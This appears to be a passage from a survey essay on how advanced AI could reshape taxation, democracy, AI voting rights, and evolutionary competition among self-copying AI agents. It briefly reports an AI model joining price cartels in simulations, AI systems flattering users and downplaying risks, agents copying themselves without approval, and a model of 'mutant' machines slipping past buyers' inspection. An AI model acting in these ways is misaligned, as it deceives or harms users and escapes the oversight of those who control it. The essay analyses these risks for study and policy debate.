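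Spending also reflects people's own wishes only if AI-made advertising and entertainment haven't largely created those wishes. Davidson responds that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished. Such copying could help protect people from addictive videos, whose effects show within a few years. It would help less against a slow loss of political influence, because nobody would look worse off than their neighbours.

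Taxes may also become harder to collect. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and pays cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes the sales, the profits and the wages. If the factory made robots that grew the family's food and did its housework, there would be no transactions to tax. The state could still tax the land and the factory, so this is mainly an argument for taxing property itself. Countries without leading AI companies would have a harder problem, because foreign companies can shift their profits to tax havens.

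Money alone may not keep politics stable. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties. If those workers mainly miss the status or purpose that their jobs gave them, larger payments will not replace it.

Kulveit and colleagues also fear that a state that depends on AI taxes would resemble a "rentier state", whose government lives on income from a resource such as oil and has little need of its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats this worry and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide extensive public services. They are better examples of states whose citizens live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers.

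Goldstein and Salib argue that the comparison with rentier states misreads its usual source, the economist Hazem Beblawi. For Beblawi, a rentier state's income must come mainly from abroad, and only a small share of the population can be involved in producing it. He wrote that even a substantial domestic rent is not sufficient. A Gulf government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a government that taxes privately owned AI needs the owners to pay. If those owners refused or shut down production, the government would lose revenue, much as it does now when workers strike.

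They are right about the definition, but their reply helps ordinary people only if ordinary people own the AI. If three companies ran nearly all of it, the government would need the cooperation of three boards of directors. Carvalho expects such companies to gain the power to bring a country to a standstill by withdrawing their systems, as workers once could by withdrawing their labor.

Norway, which has large oil revenues and a responsive government, is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points to its sovereign wealth fund, which invests oil profits in a way that plausibly benefits most citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people as workers and taxpayers. Its example shows that an established democracy can survive large resource income, but not that one can survive once it no longer needs its citizens' work.

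OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public wealth funds, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Such a fund would make the government less dependent on its citizens if the government owned the shares and collected the income, but more dependent on them if every citizen owned shares that the government then taxed.

### Whom does a leader have to please?

Goldstein and Salib's most important answer comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy in terms of whose support a leader needs. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of S whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy with majority rule, W is just over half of S. An autocracy may have an equally large selectorate on paper but a tiny winning coalition of generals, party officials and businesspeople.

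Suppose a country has 10 million voters and its leader has $100 million to spend. The leader can divide the money among supporters or build a water system worth $200 to every resident.

| | Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water system to each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 1,000 | $100,000 | $200 |
| Democracy | 5,000,001 | $20 | $200 |

Even if both leaders are equally selfish, the autocrat keeps power most cheaply by handing out cash, and the democrat by building a water system. The water system becomes the better choice once the leader needs more than 500,000 supporters. Autocrats can also keep their supporters loyal cheaply, because a supporter who deserts is unlikely to have a place under a rival. If a rival picked 1,000 new supporters at random from the same 10 million people, a deserter would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. In the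 democracy, the chance would be about one in two.

An elected leader would still need the support of five million voters even if AI did all the work. Goldstein and Salib add that concentrated ownership of AI could make redistribution easier. If one company owned all the AI, a leader could please nearly every voter by heavily taxing or seizing that company, at the expense of a few shareholders.

Pensioners are some evidence for this view. They mostly do not work and could not resist the army by force, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have no such allies.

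The argument also depends on votes deciding who is in power. A leader who loses an election leaves office because the army, the police and the civil service stop obeying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI systems followed their commands. A dictator with $100 million to spend who needed ten technicians instead of 1,000 officials could pay each technician $10 million, or pay them far less and keep the rest.

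In their interview, Goldstein and Salib consider the danger that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive. This seriously limits their reply, because selectorate theory explains why a leader who needs many supporters serves the public, but it doesn't guarantee that a leader will go on needing them.

### Elections without strikes or revolts

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known explanation of why elites gave poor people the vote. Suppose that an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the poor get 15. A revolt would permanently reduce output to 70 units a year. The poor would get all of it if the revolt succeeded and nothing if it failed. In one year out of ten the government is weak, and a revolt has a 60 per cent chance of success. In other years the chance is 10 per cent.

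In a weak year, revolting is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 units a year to the poor. The rich would rather share than risk this, but the poor expect them to stop sharing once the danger has passed. Even if the rich gave up everything in every weak year, the poor would average only

(9 × 15 + 100) / 10 = 23.5

units a year, so they revolt. The vote makes a lasting promise possible because the rich can't easily take it back. If it secures the poor 45 units every year, they do better than by revolting. The rich keep 55 units, compared with the 28 they could expect from a revolt.

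Now suppose that AI surveillance and robot police keep a revolt's chance of success at 10 per cent every year. A revolt is worth 7 units to the poor, less than the 15 they already have, so the rich have no reason to offer them the vote. Where the poor can already vote, the rich would gain 30 units a year by ending elections. Goldstein and Salib note that taking the vote away requires either broad consent or a coup. This requirement protects voters well as long as a coup needs thousands of human accomplices, but much less if control of the software is enough.

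*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the elite redistributes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolt, and therefore less when the danger shrinks. The paper cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when signs of revolution increased. It also mentions Otto von Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was trying to outbid. The paper concedes that revolts never happen in its model, because the elite always redistributes enough to prevent them, though they do happen in reality.

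There is already some evidence that surveillance can replace concessions. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. A government that can quiet protesters this way has less need to give them what they want.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons rulers might still have something to fear. New technology could make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens. AI agents with their own goals might also come into conflict with leaders, and if they were poor, they might want redistribution too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) also predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents may break the law or undermine the regime while more citizens become unemployed and angry.

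Neither reason is very reassuring for people. A government that feared homemade weapons might respond with more surveillance instead of higher benefits. If poor AI agents forced a government to share its wealth, they would be bargaining for themselves, and the government could satisfy them with computing power and give people nothing.

The rich might also redistribute because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2024) models an economy in which AI replaces skilled workers and the middle class disappears. The remaining workers buy only necessities, so many owners of factories that mass-produce other goods lose their market. These oligarchs hold all the political power, but they can't survive as oligarchs if nobody buys their products, so they have a reason to consider giving people money to buy them. They lose that reason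 if they can sell to AI agents, or if robots supply them directly, as in Carvalho's example.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power and thinks AI is more likely to concentrate it in a small group. He reasons that the few people who control the leading AI companies and the strongest governments could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. He guesses that, if developers could make AI systems do what people wanted, the loss of all human power would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

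The difference between these outcomes might be small for most people, because someone with no vote and no work gains little if a few hundred other humans still run the world. The difference matters more in the long run, since human rulers might later share power again.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares humans' possible future with what happened to kings and English aristocrats. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of them had little part in the new wealth it created. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. Both groups lost influence while keeping their property and titles, and the same could happen to humans even if their property rights were secure.

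But kings lost power through open conflict and the threat of it. The English beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and the French beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. Later monarchs gave way more peacefully, knowing what had happened to the others. The comparison therefore gives more reason to fear AI agents that can threaten people than harmless ones that slowly take over people's work.

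Davidson also sketches a version of gradual disempowerment that he finds more convincing than he expected. About twenty companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell such systems. People who let their AI systems pursue pointless projects of their own gain an advantage over rivals, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the view that AI deserves to inherit the world. More cautious people start fewer companies and slowly lose their share of the wealth. Nobody seizes power, and few people ask for a truthful adviser, although anyone could.

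He would still leave most of the work on this risk until later, because a slow process gives people time to study it and respond with the help of better AI. That is sensible if they keep the means to respond. The token tax paper instead proposes taxing AI now, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. Goldstein and Salib consider taxes aimed at AI misguided and prefer ordinary taxes and transfers. The form of the tax may matter less than the timing, since voters can most easily secure a lasting claim on AI income while the state still depends on their work.

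### Campaigns and offices run by AI

Even if elections continued, AI could also make it easier to shape what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can change public opinion at a cost and needs a majority for its policies. If 80 per cent of people oppose a policy, the elite must persuade more than 30 per cent of the population to win a vote. If opinion is evenly split, a tiny shift is enough. An elite that expects to change its own mind later therefore has a reason to keep society divided, and cheaper persuasion lets it create that division faster.

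Competition between elites changes the result. An elite with a majority may try to make opinion more uniform so that rivals can't easily reverse that majority, while an elite at a disadvantage prefers divided opinion. The model concerns elites in general and does not estimate how persuasive AI is. Its main implication for elections is that a vote can remain free and fairly counted while elites compete to shape opinion beforehand, and those with the most computing power may have an advantage in doing so.

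That would weaken the argument that voters can correct mistakes. Voters can probably tell when they are hungry or when prices have doubled, but they would find it harder to notice that officials had stopped taking their wishes seriously, especially if AI systems wrote most of the reports about what officials did.

AI may also take over much of the work of government. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make decisions but rely on AI systems to propose, write and interpret laws. Davidson sees nothing wrong with this if the systems serve people well, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. He suggests that an AI representing each citizen's political interests could help with oversight.

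Whether an AI civil service served people well would depend on whom or what it obeyed. One that obeyed the president in everything would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. If it served only its own department's interests, elected politicians might sign whatever it gave them. A system that followed the law and refused illegal orders would come closest to the protection that human officials provide now, but somebody would still have to decide who could change its instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could plant secret instructions in military AI or attackers could take it over.

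People might also lose the ability to take back work they have delegated to AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a chain of events described in Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Institutions delegate more to AI because people are slow. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, which makes it harder for them to resist further delegation. Having human staff regularly do the work themselves for a period could preserve some of those skills, but it would make government slower.

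### Votes that anyone can manufacture

AI agents with goals of their own might one day ask for the vote. Raising a human voter takes about eighteen years, and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Copying an AI system takes far less time, and its maker can largely choose its opinions. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and creating an AI voter costs $50. Anyone with $5 billion could then create as many AI voters as there are human ones. If computing costs halved every two years, creating that many would cost about $156 million after a decade.

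If every AI had a vote, one person could destroy the protection that selectorate theory describes by creating enough AI voters. The winning coalition might nominally contain 100 million voters, but a leader would have to please only the person who made them. Goldstein and Salib accept that simply giving every AI one vote would break democracy, and they discuss several remedies.

The simplest rule would deny the vote to AI systems built to carry out a particular person's wishes, since their votes would only duplicate that person's. Officials would have to distinguish such systems from AI agents with goals of their own. A rich candidate could get around the rule by creating AI agents that were free to vote as they pleased but agreed with the candidate about everything.

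A cap on the combined weight of AI votes would be harder to evade. If AI agents together had 20 per cent of the vote, people would keep 80 per cent however many copies anyone made. The AI agents could still decide close elections, and a candidate who won all their votes would need only just over 37.5 per cent of the human votes. A cap also would not stop people from buying influence within the AI share. Someone who made nine out of every ten AI voters would control 18 per cent of the total vote.

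The law could also limit how many copies an AI agent may make of itself. A limit would address the cause of the problem, but it would restrict useful work as well as voting unless the limit applied only to copies with political rights. Inspectors would have to find illegal copies, perhaps on computers in other countries.

Another proposal would require some random variation in the political views of new AI agents. If a coin toss decided which of two parties each of a million agents supported, the parties' totals would typically differ by only about 1,000 votes, so nobody would gain much political advantage by creating the agents. It is hard to decide which views to include and how often. A coin toss between two parties favours the smaller one, and a rule that copied the existing mix of opinion would tend to preserve that mix.

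Goldstein and Salib also suggest building basic liberal values into every new AI agent. That might keep the electorate from voting to abolish elections, but it would let the current government define acceptable values for future voters. The narrower the required values, the less dangerous this would be. For example, requiring a commitment to leave office after losing an election is easier to justify than requiring a position on taxes.

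Most of these rules would need constitutional protection, because an ordinary majority could otherwise repeal them as soon as it expected to benefit. Goldstein and Salib compare them with the US Senate, which gives small states extra weight, and the Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking. They expect all sides to prefer such rules if manufacturing votes is expensive, has uncertain results and could destroy a system that benefits everyone. Agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone had many AI voters.

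Denying AI agents the vote altogether would keep elections under human control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which Goldstein and Salib wrote with the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, relies on this control in its response to the fear of gradual disempowerment, arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Each AI agent given a vote would weaken this protection somewhat.

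Denying AI agents the vote also carries a risk, whether or not they have interests that matter morally, a question Goldstein and Salib leave open. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites share power with groups that could otherwise revolt. If AI agents did the work and ran the weapons, they would be the group able to revolt, and giving them the vote might be the easiest way to keep the peace. If people could no longer threaten anyone, they would need a constitution that AI agents had their own reasons to uphold.

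## Would competition decide the future?

Constitutions, elections and taxes can steer the future only while the people who rely on them can compete with rivals who do not. If nobody restrained AI agents, those that put all their resources into growth could gradually replace those that put any into other aims. Several arguments make this outcome plausible, but none shows that it is inevitable.

### Farmers and foragers

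In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as a market or an election, and compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied. An evolutionary future need not be bad.

His historical example is the spread of farming. Farming gets more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers had to move, die or start farming, and after thousands of years nearly everybody farmed. Suppose a valley could feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. A band that refused to farm could keep its way of life until farmers from the next valley wanted more land, and would then be outnumbered ten to one.

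Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because each band could decide only for itself and nobody made the decision for everyone.

Assadi treats this account as a plausible reading of the evidence. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he concedes that no early farmer left a written explanation of the choice, and he says the test is what people would have wanted beforehand. People who live in the outcome will probably approve of it, since most systems work better when their members like them. The farming example is most convincing for the first few thousand years, because a forager who could have foreseen antibiotics might have chosen farming.

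### How competition could have a permanent effect

The industrial revolution transformed farming societies. If technology stopped improving, no later revolution would displace the practices that were most competitive at that point, and they could remain dominant indefinitely. Assadi calls this a stable equilibrium.

Competition can also change what the actors want. Even if they later found a way to stop competing and choose their future together, competition would already have shaped the values behind that choice. An agreement reached after a million years could still end an equilibrium that no one wanted, but it would come too late to protect values that no one still held.

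Modern life seems to count against the idea that competition would decide the future. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would make them more competitive. Millions of people choose to have no children. For centuries, constitutions and religions have kept features that give the people who follow them no obvious advantage.

Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. First, people can afford uncompetitive habits because output has grown faster than population, a period Hanson calls the "dreamtime". It would end if the population caught up, and if workers were software, a few owners who kept copying them would be enough to make that happen. Second, technology has changed too quickly for selection to eliminate uncompetitive habits. Generals are said to prepare for the last war, which is a mistake only because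 the next war is different. If weapons stayed the same for ten thousand years, armies with bad habits would have time to disappear.

Selection can favour a behaviour even if no one understands why it works. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi describes caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. He says the bones made their choice random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. A population of AI agents could likewise acquire habits that helped it spread, whatever reasons the agents gave for them.

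### How selection would work on AI agents

Selection requires agents that differ from each other, copies that resemble their originals, and differences that affect how many copies get made. AI agents could easily meet these conditions. Software takes little time to copy, so a generation could be very short. An agent or its developer could also edit the agent's mind directly instead of waiting for a beneficial random mutation.

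In Hanson's economy of copied workers, competition pushes pay down to the cost of running a copy. If that cost is $2 an hour, an agent that spends one hour in twenty on music earns an average of $1.90 for every hour it runs, and eventually it cannot pay for its computer. Agents with no interest in music survive, so music could vanish from the economy even though no one disliked it.

Assadi expects selection to favour digital minds that are better at their jobs, perhaps because they focus better, enjoy work more or are more afraid of doing badly. Joy and fear are very different for the mind itself, but competition would not favour one over the other if both produced the same output.

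Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes one scenario in which uploaded people find it cheaper to hire specialised software for arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions than to use their own abilities. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The result may be a highly productive economy of specialised modules in which nothing is conscious.

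In Bostrom's other scenario, beings are still conscious but have no leisure. Humour, love, dancing and friendship presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not stay useful. The most competitive life might consist entirely of dull, repetitive work. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, which could set the terms of competition.

The loss of leisure is easier to foresee than the loss of consciousness, because leisure plainly uses time that an agent could sell. Consciousness may not take up any such time. If it comes automatically with certain kinds of intelligent processing, selection cannot remove it without removing the intelligence too. Hanson notes in *AI is Acceleration* that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, so every large change to a mind carries some risk of losing consciousness. Competition might lead to many such changes before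 anyone could check whether the minds were still conscious.

Agents might also change their own goals deliberately. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent could adopt a new preference because doing so would serve its present goal better. In bargaining, for instance, it helps to be less eager for a deal. Suppose two agents can share a gain of $100 if they agree on how to split it. If both are flexible, each gets $50. If one makes itself unable to accept less than $70, it gets $70 and the other gets $30. If both do so, there is no deal and neither gets anything. Hadfield and Koh warn that people who choose their agents' preferences in this way could start a race to the bottom. An agent that altered itself for every negotiation might end up with goals quite unlike its original ones, even if no agent ever died or copied itself.

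But selection need not make AI selfish. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeders who let only gentle dogs reproduce get gentler dogs. Similarly, developers and customers now decide which AI models to copy, and they sometimes favour good conduct. For example, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, but its successor did not.

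That protection depends on someone other than the agent deciding whether it is copied. An agent that earned its own money could pay for copies of itself without a developer or customer approving of its character. Customers would still influence which agents prospered, but only through what they bought, and they might never learn how an agent treated its competitors or what it did with its profits.

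### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) sets out the model mentioned earlier, in which "mutant" machines take over an economy. The machines use electricity to produce both consumer goods and new machines. People own the firms and the fixed supply of electricity, and they can unplug any machine but cannot rewrite its software. The software determines how many new machines each machine builds before it switches to consumer goods. Each machine copies its software onto the machines it builds, and small copying errors occasionally change that number.

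As an illustration, suppose a machine lasts one period, there are 100 units of electricity, and H machines together produce 400H / (H + 100) units of output.

| | Number of machines | Output per machine | Output used for new machines | Output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for people | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines build only machines | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0 |

In the best outcome, each machine builds one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. A mutant that builds 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods leaves 10 per cent more machines in each generation. If one machine in a million were a mutant at the start and the electricity supply to each machine stayed the same, there would be as many mutants as normal machines after about 145 generations.

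Whether the market stops mutants, the machines that copy themselves too much, depends on how well buyers can identify them. If buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, the price of mutants can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply, and the mutants die out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, mutants get as much electricity as the others and spread.

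Ely and Szentes consider the case between these two the most realistic. Buyers see a slightly inaccurate measure of how many machines the seller's machine has built, and they can refuse any whose measure looks abnormal. A mutant still spreads if

(machines it builds) × (chance that its measure looks normal) > 1

Suppose that the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line as its size increases, reaching zero at 0.1. A mutant that builds 1.1 machines then looks normal half the time. If buyers scrap everything it builds the rest of the time, it leaves an average of 0.55 machines and dies out. But under the same rule, a mutant that builds 1.01 machines looks normal 99.5 per cent of the time and leaves an average of about 1.005, so it spreads.

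More accurate measurement does not solve the problem, because a smaller mutation can always get through. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers see the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people consume nothing. They do not establish how long this would take, and good inspection could delay the disaster for a very long time. In the example, the fastest-growing mutants need about 140 generations to double in number. If the errors were ten times smaller, they would need about 14,000.

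The model also assumes that people have few defences. When the machines take over, electricity and machines both have a price of zero, so the owners of the electricity would lose nothing by agreeing to switch machines off. A government could ration power or recall suspicious machines. To stop errors from accumulating, manufacturers could install software from a protected master copy instead of letting each machine pass on its own code. This would help less if AI systems designed better successors, because a new design would have no master copy. And if AI agents owned the power stations, people could not cut off their power.

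### Colonists with nothing to spare

Space might give competition more time and room than Earth could. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who send "seeds" to stars or other places rich in resources. Each seed that arrives builds a colony, which grows and launches more seeds. The first to arrive keeps the place, because property rights are hard to enforce ahead of ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

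Selection determines which colonies reach the front. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, leaving two successors. Some of its descendants could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther and, even with fewer survivors, keep their line going and pull ahead of the others. This advantage runs out only when each colony at the front leaves an average of one successor and advances as fast as it can without dying out.

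Anything that delays colonists in such a race puts them at a disadvantage. Colonists who advance ten light years every 50 years will have covered 20,000 light years after 100,000 years. If others spend an extra ten years at each stop on art or scholarship, they will be more than 3,300 light years behind, and the best sites ahead of them will be taken.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the colonists' lives as hard and nearly free of luxuries, though they can still find value, nobility and happiness in them. He assumes that technology has stopped improving much, that everyone has about the same technology, and that a seed cannot make the whole journey in one trip. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that all his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

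Hanson's assumption about short trips matters most. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that short trips create many generations and so give selection plenty of time to act. If civilisations instead sent probes over very long distances, settlement would take few generations and use limited resources, and the people who launched the probes would have much more influence over the colonies.

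Hanson's model is also less informative about regions behind the front. Most of their inhabitants leave to try to catch up, and large amounts of resources may remain unused. Other groups with different aims might later use these resources, if they could defend what they took. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones that seek growth for its own sake. One reader who replied to Carlsmith guessed that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, and thought the danger greater if attackers had the advantage in space.

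Colonists would be easiest to restrain early, while the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating and can send faster ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its technology stops improving, colonists with a head start can stay out of reach.

### Descendants with other values

Hanson doubts that changing values are a problem specific to AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, he observes that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved. They have also eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors. Ancestors have still made great sacrifices to help their descendants prosper. Hanson regards AIs as descendants because people create them and they inherit many human features. He therefore expects them to change their priorities and win conflicts with humans. To prevent this, people would need unprecedented powers over their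 descendants.

Hanson also expects competition to reach parts of life that it now leaves mostly alone. Capitalism made work more regimented, but people used their growing wealth to keep love, friendship and parenting relatively free. He thinks selection on these parts of culture has become so weak that they have drifted away from what helps a culture survive, and that they will eventually have to become competitive again. Large populations of AIs working for subsistence wages could make that happen sooner.

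The historical pattern is real, but its causes may not apply to AI. Parents cannot choose their children's values exactly, and each generation dies and leaves its institutions to the next. A developer can inspect an AI system, retrain it and keep an old version. These are the unprecedented powers that Hanson says would be necessary. Because people have not had them before, the pattern cannot show whether people could use them well. The pattern is a better guide to AI agents that are already independent, because their makers could no longer retrain them.

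### Three ways to prevent it, and a calculation

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to spread;
- strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers hold each other to the same restraint;
- a strong defensive advantage, which would let communities ignore their competitors and survive.

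He suggests that without any of them an evolutionary future would be hard to avoid. If it would be certain, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not recommend any numbers. As an illustration, suppose that the three chances of absence are 60, 70 and 70 per cent. The result is

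0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29

or about 29 per cent. This assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first. If there were a 10 per cent chance of that, the figure would fall to about 26 per cent.

The second and third chances are conditional. Whatever prevented a world government, such as deep distrust between great powers, would probably make coordination less likely too. If that raised the chance of no coordination from 70 to 90 per cent, the result would rise to 38 per cent.

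To put the result below 1 per cent, someone would have to be 99 per cent sure of one of the three conditions, or about 78 per cent sure of each. The calculation is most useful for checking such confidence. It cannot give a reliable estimate, because nobody has good evidence for any of the three numbers.

### Is it inevitable without them?

The calculation gives a lower bound only if competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. Assadi's definition concerns what people would have chosen, but he said on Hear This Idea that he focuses on whether they could choose at all. People who could not choose their future would not necessarily have rejected it. Unplanned competition between inventors and firms has helped make most people far richer and longer-lived than their ancestors, and many of those ancestors might have chosen that result.

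Even without control, an unwanted outcome requires selection that is strong, lasts long enough, and favours traits that conflict with what people wanted. If only half of the worlds without a government, coordination or defence met these conditions, those worlds would contribute about 15 percentage points in the example instead of 29.

The estimate could also be too low, because meeting one of the three conditions does not guarantee that people will choose their future. A world government might collapse after a million years, which is a tiny part of the time the Earth may support life. It might also choose badly because it could not foresee the consequences. Civilisations from different planets could start competing again whenever they met.

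Competitors might protect their values by being patient. A group that valued art could work and expand as fast as its rivals, then spend its wealth on art once the group was safe. Assadi credits this idea to the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Patience removes much of the advantage of wanting only growth, because both kinds of group behave alike while they compete. But the patient group must remember what it was waiting for, and it must eventually become safe. If the competition never ended, its members would keep postponing art and live just as their rivals do.

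AI could make such a long wait possible. Human institutions pass on their aims through writing and teaching, which lose information, and the people who understood those aims die. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age and could use digital error correction, and that people could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Even simple error correction is powerful. If three copies of a file each have a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among them will be wrong about three times in a million.

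However, preserving a goal is harder than preserving a file. A system has to change in order to learn, and as it learns it might come to interpret the same goal differently. A more capable successor might also have a quite different design, and someone would then have to translate the old goal into the new system and check the result.

Perfect preservation would keep values from changing within a line of agents that used it, but it would not stop another line from replacing that one. An agent that kept its love of music would still go bankrupt at $2 an hour if it insisted on playing every day. Others could edit themselves to work harder, and their copies would take its place.

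AI systems with stable goals would make the most difference if they also enforced the rules. Assadi suggests that AI could do most of the work, make the most important decisions and uphold the law, so that a civilisation's values never changed. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had chosen the systems' goals. That group could be very small, and everyone else might have chosen a different future.

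## Could people retreat from advanced technology?

People who disliked where competition was leading could try to withdraw from it. All of humanity could give up advanced AI, one country could do without it while others carried on, or communities could live apart inside a high-technology society. Small communities have the best record so far, but they survive because stronger societies protect and tolerate them. A country would have to keep out neighbours with far better technology. To sustain a worldwide retreat, humanity would have to stop every defector.

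| Who retreats | Enforcement | Defence | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humanity | Someone has to find and stop every secret project | Nobody needs it unless somebody defects | Everyone has to accept the ban or submit to it |
| One country | The government has to control its own companies, researchers and imports | The country has to hold out against much stronger neighbours | Neighbours have to leave the country alone if it cannot defend itself |
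| A community | Members have to keep the rules, and enough of their children have to stay | The surrounding state provides it | The surrounding state has to allow unusual schools and ways of life |

A worldwide ban is the most fragile form of retreat over long periods. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within 1,000 years. A community that breaks up can start again elsewhere, but a defector who built advanced AI might become too powerful for anyone to restore the ban.

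### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for a worldwide retreat in a well-known Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He was most worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow.

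The ability of new technologies to copy themselves was central to Joy's argument. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large programme, but someone who wanted to release an engineered virus might need little more than knowledge, and the virus would then spread by itself. Joy also pointed out that governments had developed the worst weapons of the twentieth century, whereas companies were developing the new technologies and expected to make a lot of money from them.

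Joy considered two alternatives, settling space quickly and building shields against each technology, and rejected both. Settling space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. As a shield, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the Earth, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it might malfunction and attack living things. He expected developing any such shield to be at least as dangerous as the technology it was meant to guard against.

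Joy thought inspectors could verify relinquishment, but only with great effort. In the Wired essay, he argued that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a legitimate one. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that instruments can measure, and governments could keep most weapons work in their own laboratories. Computing is harder to inspect because the same data centre can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. For verification, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report dangerous work. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

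*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The standard objection is that only the most responsible developers would stop, leaving the technology to their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because rivals would carry on and, in his view, authoritarian states must not build it first. He runs Anthropic, which would lose most of its business if AI development stopped.

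This is a good objection to stopping unilaterally, but Joy wanted everyone to stop and submit to inspection. Whether they would agree depends on what they expect the winner of the race to get. Two governments that both expect to lose control of advanced AI have little to gain by cheating. If either expects AI to make it the strongest power on Earth, it may be tempted to cheat even if it would probably be caught. Tegmark expected his "reversion" scenario to need a global totalitarian state because of this temptation.

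### When restraint has lasted

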